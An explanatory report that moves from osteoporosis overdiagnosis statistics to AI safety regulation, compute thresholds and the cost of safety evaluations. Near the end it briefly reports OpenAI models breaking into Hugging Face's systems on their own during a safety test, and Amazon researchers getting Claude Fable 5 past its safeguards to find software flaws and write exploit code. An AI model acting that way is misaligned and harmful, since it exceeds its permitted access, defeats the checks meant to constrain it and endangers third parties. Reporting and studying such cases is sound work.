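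How many of the women who started a drug were at low risk? Bejaimal and Jiang report that half of the questionable prescriptions, the 66%, went to women under 65 without risk factors, and so does Balbi, in *Are Women Being Overtreated for Osteoporosis?* Harding instead reports that such women made up half of everyone who started a drug. Both statements can be true, but they give different numbers:

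- Half of the questionable prescriptions is about 630 women. Some 3,690 low-risk women had a first scan, so about 17% of them started a drug that the scan did not justify.
- Half of all the prescriptions is about 956 women. That would mean about 26% of the low-risk women started a drug, including those who did have osteoporosis at a recommended site.

On either reading, most low-risk women who had a scan did not then take a drug. But one in six is a lot for a group in which most women did not meet the guidelines for a scan.

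Studies in other countries also find unnecessary treatment, usually alongside too little treatment of people who need it. *Osteoporosis treatment gap and prescribing patterns in Ireland* found no clear reason for treatment in 32.5% of the patients taking an osteoporosis drug, while 60.9% of those with a clear reason were not taking one. Such estimates depend heavily on which guideline researchers use. *Overuse and Underuse of Antiosteoporotic Treatments According to Highly Influential Osteoporosis Guidelines* compared the prescriptions of women aged 50 and over in Valencia, Spain, with several leading guidelines. Overuse ranged from 42% to 78%, because the strictest guideline recommends treatment for fewer than 9% of these women and the least strict for more than 44%.

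Doctors' habits also change, and the UC Davis records are more than a decade old. *Trends in bisphosphonate initiation within an integrated healthcare delivery system* followed women in southern California who started a bisphosphonate, usually the first-choice bone drug. Among those who had never had a fracture, the share under 65 fell from 42% in 2007 to 21% in 2012.

### How many of the labels are overdiagnoses?

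Even if doctors followed every rule, some women would take a drug to prevent a fracture that was never going to happen. Gates and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the Canadian guideline, tried to estimate how many. They counted a woman as overdiagnosed if screening labelled her as high risk, she would not otherwise have known, and she would never have had a fragility fracture. No trial had reported this, so they calculated it from the English trial, SCOOP, and the Dutch one, SOS:

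share overdiagnosed = share labelled high risk × (1 − average chance of fracture among those labelled)

In SCOOP, 14.4% of the screening group were labelled high-risk. These women had a 17.9% chance of breaking a hip within ten years, so 82.1% of them, or 11.8% of the whole screening group, would not break one in that time.

| Women counted | Labelled high risk | Average ten-year chance of fracture | Overdiagnosed, as a share of women counted | Overdiagnosed, as a share of labels |
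|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOP, whole screening group | 14.4% | 17.9% (hip) | 11.8% | 82% |
| SOS, whole screening group | 25.4% | 23.9% (any major fracture) | 19.3% | 76% |
| SCOOP, only those referred for a scan | 29.3% | 17.9% (hip) | 24.1% | 82% |

The lowest estimate, 11.8%, and the highest, 24.1%, both count the same 737 or so overdiagnosed women in SCOOP. The lowest divides them by the 6,233 women in the screening group, and the highest by the 3,064 whose questionnaires qualified them for a scan. The calculation shows that the 12% in the review's abstract is a share of all the women offered screening, although the abstract gives it as a share of the women above the treatment threshold. About four in five of the women who got the label were overdiagnosed.

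The SCOOP estimate is probably too high. It counts only broken hips, so a woman who would have broken her wrist or spine counts as overdiagnosed, although the definition covers any fragility fracture. The high-risk women had an average 30.0% chance of a major fracture of any kind, which reduces the estimate to about 10% of the women screened, or 70% of those labelled. The calculation also stops at ten years, and many women of 72 will live longer than that. Gates and colleagues have little confidence in the exact numbers, partly because the average risk published for SCOOP came from the questionnaire without the scan.

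Another objection is to the method itself, which would find overdiagnosis in any prevention programme. Of 100 people who each have a 20% chance of a fracture, about 80 will not have one. The formula counts those 80 as overdiagnosed even if every estimate was right and the drug works perfectly. Overdiagnosis of cancer is different because some tumours would never have grown enough to cause symptoms, and a patient with such a tumour gains nothing from surgery. A woman with a 20% chance of a fracture has something to gain when she starts a drug, even though she will probably not need it.

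It is true that four in five labels were not mistakes, but doctors can still use the estimate to see how many women live with the label, and perhaps take the drug, for each one who would have had a fracture. That number grows as risk falls. The Task Force figures imply that 131 of every 1,000 American women aged 50 to 64 have osteoporosis. If their chance of a major fracture over ten years were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 13 of them would have a fracture and 118 would count as overdiagnosed. That is 90% of the labels, compared with 70% for the same kind of fracture in SCOOP. The published estimates come only from older women, and nobody has made a proper one for low-risk people.

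A scan can also spare people treatment. In SCOOP, 3,064 women were at raised risk based on the questionnaires, but only 898 were still above the treatment threshold after the scan. The thresholds before and after the scan were fairly similar, so doctors who relied on the questionnaires alone might have offered drugs to about three times as many women.

### What the label and the drugs do to people

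The SCOOP researchers found no more anxiety in the screening group than in the comparison group. They also measured quality of life, and the screening group scored 0.3 points lower on a mental health scale from 0 to 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is reassuring about the programme as a whole but is weaker evidence about the women labelled high-risk. They made up only 14% of the screening group, so a two-point drop in each of their scores would have lowered the group's average by only 0.3. A low-risk woman who expected a clean result might also take the news harder than a woman of 75 who has seen friends break their hips, but no trial has tested that.

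The evidence on the drugs is better. Gates and colleagues measured the benefits by pooling trials in postmenopausal women, most of whom had never had a fracture, and took data on side effects from earlier reviews. They looked at bisphosphonates, such as alendronate and zoledronate, and at denosumab, an injection that also slows bone loss.

| Outcome | Drug | Change per 1,000 people treated | Certainty |
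|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility fractures that caused symptoms | Bisphosphonates | 11 fewer | Moderate |
| Hip fractures | Bisphosphonates | 3 fewer | Low |
| Mild stomach or bowel trouble | Alendronate | 16 more | Moderate |
| Flu-like symptoms | Zoledronate | 143 more | Moderate |
| Mild stomach or bowel trouble | Denosumab | 65 more | Moderate |
| Death of bone tissue in the jaw | Bisphosphonates | 0.22 more | Low |
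| Unusual fractures of the thigh bone | Bisphosphonates | 0.06 to 0.08 more | Low |

The side effects people are likely to notice are mostly mild. Bisphosphonates probably make little or no difference to serious adverse events overall, or to heart attacks and strokes. The evidence on damage to the jaw and thigh bone comes largely from cohort studies, which follow people who take a drug and people who don't, without assigning them at random. These studies can detect harms too rare to show up in trials, but the people who take the drug may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. It is still unclear how often people who stop denosumab have several new spinal fractures in quick succession.

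By this comparison, the women in these trials were better off with treatment. About 11 in 1,000 avoided a fracture, while on these estimates about 0.3 in 1,000 would suffer serious damage to the jaw or thigh bone. A low-risk woman has less to gain, but there is no reason to expect side effects to be rarer for her. The trials also treated people for only two years on average. A woman who starts at 55 may take a drug for much longer, and short trials provide little evidence about the effects of long-term use.

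### Is bone fragility itself overdiagnosed?

Järvinen and colleagues, whose 2015 article criticised the 1994 definition of osteoporosis, object to much more than scans in low-risk women. They argue that most hip fractures happen because a frail old person falls, and that bone drugs do not prevent falls. A programme to find osteoporosis will also miss most of the people who break a hip. By their calculation, 175 women have to take a drug for three years to prevent one broken hip, and American guidelines had made about three quarters of white women over 65 candidates for treatment. They concluded that drugs could reduce hip fractures only marginally, while causing worry and side effects and using money that could do more for old people's health elsewhere.

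Gates and colleagues' later and larger review supports the figure for hip fractures. Its own figure is even less favourable, with 345 women treated to prevent one broken hip, though the period was shorter and few of the women had already had a fracture. But treatment prevents other fractures too, and in the same trials doctors had to treat 90 women to prevent one fragility fracture of any kind. An argument that counts only hips leaves out broken wrists, which are much less serious, and painful collapsed vertebrae, which can be serious injuries.

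The argument about falls is weaker, because a drug can prevent a fracture without preventing the fall if it makes the bone less likely to break. The benefit in SCOOP, ROSE and SOS, which all reported after the article appeared, suggests that drugs can do this. The benefit was small, as Järvinen and colleagues had predicted.

Bone specialists also reply that undertreatment is the more serious failure. Schafer told Reuters Health that many people who have already had a fragility fracture never get a scan, although they are among the most likely to have another. The Irish figures support her, since most people with a clear reason for treatment were not getting it. This does not refute Järvinen and colleagues, because a health system can treat both too many people at low risk and too few at high risk. UC Davis seems to have made both mistakes in choosing whom to scan.

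Most of this dispute concerns women over 65, for whom the evidence is good enough to support a debate. Specialists who defend screening for older women, such as Schafer, can agree with its critics that doctors have been giving drugs to younger women who do not need them.

### How much of the case rests on harm?

People often advise against scanning low-risk people because it leads to false positives and unnecessary treatment. What happened at UC Davis can fairly be called unnecessary treatment. False positives are a smaller part of the case than this explanation implies, because many came from the way one health system reported its scans, and it has since changed its reports.

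The UC Davis and drug trial figures allow a rough estimate of the physical harm from unnecessary treatment. If 1,000 low-risk women had a scan, about 170 would start a drug that the scan did not justify. If all 170 took alendronate, about three would have stomach or bowel trouble because of it. Serious damage to the jaw or thigh bone would affect about one woman for every 20,000 scanned. Even if the drug prevented only a tenth as many fractures in these women as in the trials, it would prevent one for about every 5,000 scanned.

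These numbers combine different groups of women and rely on uncertain estimates of rare harms, so they cannot show that scanning low-risk women does more good than harm. They do suggest that serious injuries from the drugs are too rare to be a sufficient reason not to scan them. The remaining objection is that the 170 women take a drug for years, and perhaps worry about their bones, for a benefit that is probably very small.

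The rest of the case against scanning low-risk people is that no trial has shown it prevents fractures, and every scan uses money and staff time. Amarnath and colleagues, who documented the overuse, similarly write that the campaign against these scans is "perhaps best justified on the grounds of unfavorable cost-effectiveness", rather than on the grounds that the scans do more harm than good.

The argument that a test wastes resources is strongest where those resources would do more good elsewhere. At UC Davis, more than 40% of women aged 65 to 74 went seven years without the scan that the guidelines recommended, while many younger women had one they probably did not need. But the study does not show that the younger women's scans kept older women from getting theirs. In 2013 the health system began reminding doctors when a woman of 65 or over had not had a scan, but the reminder did nothing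 to discourage scans in younger women at low risk.

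## Which AI systems have to undergo safety evaluation now?

Most bone guidelines start with age, because doctors can check it easily and fracture risk rises with it. Laws on AI mostly start with the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers know this figure before they test the model, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, though experts disagree about how well computation predicts danger. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Models above a set number, called a compute threshold, fall under stricter rules.

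The European Union requires developers to test models above its threshold. American states require developers to disclose how they manage risks, and the US federal government only invites them to share models before release. Much of the testing is therefore voluntary.

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. That amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At this level, the Act requires developers to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but not to test for severe dangers.

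That duty applies to models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out how a model qualifies. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) is as capable as the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including benchmark results and the number of users. Similarly, American doctors may scan older women's bone density on the basis of age alone but need a further reason to scan younger women.

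Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. In the notification, they can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The model stays in the group while the Commission considers the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. The burden of proof is on the developer, who also has the best information about the model.

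*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not list particular tests, and it leaves the testing to the developer.

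A voluntary Code of Practice explains much of what these duties involve, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Under its safety section, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market and again if circumstances change enough. They also run lighter, often automated tests at chosen points during the model's life, and do not have to repeat earlier work that still applies.

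A company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so most adapted versions need no new assessment. The Commission's guidance also covers a model used only inside a company if the model is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

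The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

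### Rules for risky uses

The AI Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, based on what they are used for. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes this category as covering AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and AI used for any of a list of sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and policing.

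Whether a system is high-risk in this sense doesn't depend on how much computation was used to train it. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if its developer trained it on a laptop, while a model trained with 10^26 FLOP isn't high-risk in this sense until somebody puts it to a listed use. Tests for a hiring program would check its accuracy and its treatment of different groups of applicants, while tests for a systemic-risk model would check such things as whether it could help someone build a weapon.

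For now, the EU's testing rules cover only the largest models, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards developers are meant to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

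### American laws mostly require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

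New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two figures. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out its terms. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish reports on its models and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but only those above the revenue threshold must register with the state and publish a safety framework. The law is aimed at catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

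The revenue threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. If a start-up and a large company trained equally capable models, only the large company would have to publish a framework. The rule makes sense because it spares small companies a burden they may not be able to handle, and few of them can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP anyway. But the rule wouldn't cover a newcomer with little funding that found a cheaper way to reach the same capabilities.

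None of these states prescribes a set of tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach also makes testing partly compulsory, since a company that publishes a promise to test its models can be held to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency is not enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. This objection also applies to the EU's rules, which rely mainly on the developer's own tests.

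*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that New York State is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' frameworks. It also reports that, at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed an independent safety test.

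There is no general federal law on the safety of private AI systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers may then give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, but they don't have to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order expressly rules out using this system to create mandatory licensing.

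Selecting models by capability avoids having to guess what they can do from the amount of computation, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it qualifies for further scrutiny. The public also cannot judge where the threshold is. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

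Two drafts in Congress would go further, but neither is law. A bipartisan House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government stop a model's release.

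| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who or what it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Testing by the developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 | Systems for listed uses or in regulated products | Testing and other checks |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Disclosure |
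| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; some duties only above $500 million revenue | Disclosure and, for large developers, registration |
| US executive order | Voluntary | Models that reach a secret score on a cyber test | None; early access is optional |

### What companies and government institutes choose to test

Leading developers began writing their own testing rules before any of these laws applied. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of improvements made without training a new model from scratch. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests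 after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of such improvements. Both companies have since issued newer versions.

OpenAI relied less on numbers in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It promised to assess every frontier model it planned to release, and AI agents that substantially advanced what its systems could do, even if only its staff used them. A big change in how people could use an existing model, such as releasing it for anyone to download, could also require a new assessment.

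The EU applies the same threshold to every developer, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared each new model with their own earlier ones. Under the companies' approach, a model far above 10^25 FLOP may need little new testing if it can do no more than the previous one. This resembles a doctor's decision not to repeat a recent scan. It is sensible only if the earlier assessment was sound and the new model really is similar, and the company itself judges whether both conditions are met.

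Government institutes are more independent but have less power. The UK AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce, so before a release it can test only what developers agree to share. In 2024 it said it would choose models based on the estimated risk from their harmful capabilities and how accessible they would be. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. Google and Microsoft agreed in spring 2026 to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

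Outside auditors also have to negotiate with developers. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers do share more, they usually do so under individual contracts, and they can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Which models outsiders examine most closely therefore depends partly on which developers are most willing to give them access. Screening programmes have a similar problem, since people who accept an invitation often differ from those who don't.

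Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of outside audit for all frontier AI, which they define as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, and a deeper audit for the companies closest to the frontier. They would audit the whole company as well as its individual models, because a model can cause harm without being released.

### How many models do the thresholds cover?

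Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. Its wider database contained more than 3,700 models, so the 33 were about 0.9% of the total and all 55 would be about 1.5%. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and eight had no numerical estimate.

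The list stops around the middle of 2025, so more models now exceed each threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the research centre GovAI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

These percentages are only a rough guide to the share of models that developers must test. Epoch's database includes many old research models that nobody would consider testing, which makes the share look small. It also leaves out most models published online. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than a million, though most are modified copies of others. The models above the threshold are a tiny fraction of one percent of that total, but the large ones probably account for much of the AI use that safety evaluations are meant to protect.

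Not every model above the threshold has to undergo testing now. Almost all of the 33 models above it came out before August 2025, so under the EU's transitional rule their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Some never went on sale in Europe.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling which models are above the threshold. Epoch rated its estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models. Where developers had disclosed too little, it often estimated training computation from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose training computation was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly have put it above the EU's threshold. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers to report their own figures.

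### Should the EU raise its threshold?

When EU lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, only a handful of models were above it. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch's list includes two models from Mistral, a French developer, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude both, but also GPT-4 and most other models with an estimate.

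The French and German governments have a commercial interest in the change, but some safety experts also support revising the threshold, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, so if all of them sold their models in Europe, the number of companies covered was already near the top of that range by mid-2025.

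The chairs also suggested ways to narrow the group without raising the computation threshold. The Commission could decide quickly when a developer contests the presumption, measure capability as well as computation, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The chairs thought the Commission's AI safety unit needed 100 staff. A small unit supervising hundreds of models can give each one little attention, so there is a safety reason to keep the group small.

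Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, a model of fixed ability should eventually no longer qualify. On that reading, the threshold has to rise. But a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer because a rival has released a better one. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, this is a reason to lower the threshold.

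A threshold that rises as the best models improve could make a dangerous model look ordinary, much as comparing old people's bones only with one another would hide their risk. But a rising threshold also keeps regulators' attention on models whose abilities nobody has seen before.

The Commission can change the threshold by itself, without reopening the whole Act, and in July 2025 it was planning to brief EU governments on an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. At the end of July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission raises it, it could continue to designate smaller models one at a time, but it would have to find the dangerous ones without a notice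 from their developers.

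## What does an AI safety audit cost, and what follows an alarm?

Published prices for testing an AI model range from a few dollars to several million, depending mainly on how much human work it takes to write and run the test. Acting on a bad result can also cause significant losses, and much of the loss falls on people who were using the model for harmless purposes.

### Automated tests

The cheapest tests are tasks that a model can attempt without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks and let each model process up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. One attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Irregular, a security company, ran similar tests at costs ranging from less than $1 to almost $100.

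A model may fail a task once and solve it the next time, so evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At AISI's average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. A lower token limit would save money, but the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after staff raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the one before.

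Tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, can cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once through nine such tests cost about $40,000. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. These tests measured general skills such as coding and web browsing, but a safety evaluation with equally long tasks would cost a similar amount to run.

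Writing the tasks also costs money. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of building two sets of biology questions at $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (METR, 2026). Evaluators can reuse such questions on every new model, which spreads the cost. But models now outperform experts on most biology tests within months, and after that a high score no longer helps to rule out danger. Developers then need a harder test, so the cost of building one recurs.

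Harder tests can require expensive information. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a hacking test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

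| Item | Cost | Pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at an AISI hacking task | About $10 | Running |
| One agent replicating 20 research papers (PaperBench) | About $9,500 | Running |
| Nine models on nine agent tests, once each | About $40,000 | Running |
| Information about one unpublished software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 | Building |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | Building |
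| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Building |
| Laboratory trial with 153 beginners | $1.9 million | Both |

### Tests that need people

A model that beats experts at virology questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. To test whether it helps, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, the last item in the table. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

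Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the trial paid for more than 22,000 hours of their time. The total cost was about $12,400 per participant. The trial also took a team of four more than a year. One of METR's researchers helped to run it, and METR considers skilled organisers harder to find than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so including another model in the same trial would cost little more.

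Even this trial was too small to settle the question. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of the others completed the main sequence of tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so a firm answer would have needed more people or more time. Most such studies are smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of how much AI helps people, and found that the median study had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000.

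Recruitment is part of the expense. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in which researchers invited more than 7,000 people, checked over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams. People can also be the main cost when the test is only a conversation, because somebody has to judge the answers. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), an evaluation of mental health conversations, used nearly 125,000 requests to AI models, but its largest cost was 218 hours of human work.

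These studies are also slow. Companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training, and four new leading models came out while the biology trial was running. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Some models would then be on sale for months before a trial covered them, which METR considers tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

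### What a full outside audit adds

Brundage and colleagues want a full audit to cover how the model works internally, how the company trained it, and how the company divides its computing power and makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and read confidential records, sometimes on the company's premises under strict secrecy agreements. They would also watch for changes, because a model update can make a finding outdated within days.

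No company or auditor appears to have published a price for an audit this thorough. The nearest figure is rough and covers only testing. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier suggested that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. He explained that the expense could be worthwhile because the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year, so an expensive test today can show what many people will soon be able to afford.

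A few million dollars is not much for a leading developer. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so the whole biology trial would add 2% to 4%. Delay and the exposure of secrets may matter more to such a company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that more time lets outsiders test a model more deeply, but requires more supervision by the company and may delay the release. In July 2026 some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several groups often had to share one connection with a cap on its use, so they could not run large tests even if they had the money.

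Testing capable models can also do damage. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during a safety test. Evaluators therefore have to pay for secure environments when they test models that can hack. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build an environment that can contain a system much smarter than its makers.

### Who pays, and can small developers afford it?

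Developers pay for the tests they run on their own models, and taxpayers fund the government institutes. Outside audits are harder to fund well, because an auditor who depends on the audited company for fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Auditors also depend on companies for access, which companies grant voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," Chan said.

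Pooled funding is one alternative. The biology trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological threats. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it. METR suggests that AI companies could contribute jointly to later trials or that government institutes could run them.

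Small developers may find testing much harder to afford. A $1.9 million trial would cost 0.4% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the level at which California's main duties begin, but 38% for one that earns $5 million. If the law required such a trial, the smaller company might drop its product. This concern is reasonable, but nobody seems to have counted how many products developers have abandoned because of testing costs. The problem is also smaller than the prices of the most expensive tests suggest, because most small developers build on other companies' models or train models far below the legal thresholds.

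The usual reply is that regulators can ask less of small companies and low-risk models. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that EU law already requires this kind of adjustment. Regulators cannot demand an evaluation if a less burdensome one would be equally informative, or if its burden clearly outweighs what it would reveal. When weighing the burden, they should consider factors such as the developer's size and capacity, how it distributes the model, whether it created its own difficulties, and how much the evaluation would disrupt its business. They should count the cost of developing a test and fitting it into the company's systems separately from the cost of running it. Both lead authors work at the European AI Office, which supervises these duties, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They concede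 that nobody yet has a good method for comparing an evaluation's value with its burden.

As with California's revenue threshold, scaling audits to company size could let a small company's dangerous model escape scrutiny. Mougan and colleagues want testing to continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, so a small developer with a risky model could still face a large bill. Sharing test results would reduce that bill without weakening the test. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, and rarely publish results in enough detail for others to reuse them.

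### From an alarm to a safeguard

Developers who get an alarming result can delay the release, restrict who may use the model, or train it to refuse dangerous requests. They can also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. These measures correspond to a prescription in medicine, and developers often combine several.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter filters against help with weapons of mass destruction and stronger protection against theft of the model because it could not rule out a danger. Google and OpenAI reported similar uncertainty about their own models that year, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

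The laboratory trial later provided some evidence on whether the filters had been necessary. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 with the filters off were no more likely than the internet group to complete the main tasks. But the participants were beginners, so the trial cannot show what a more skilled user might have done. The results also came out nine months after the release, and waiting for them would have left the model without the filters during that time. Another reason to act early, according to METR, is that good filters take months to develop and they get better with use.

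In June 2026 the US government acted on an alarm from outside the developer. Anthropic had released one model in two forms on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, with fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government approved returning Mythos 5 to some organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government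 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

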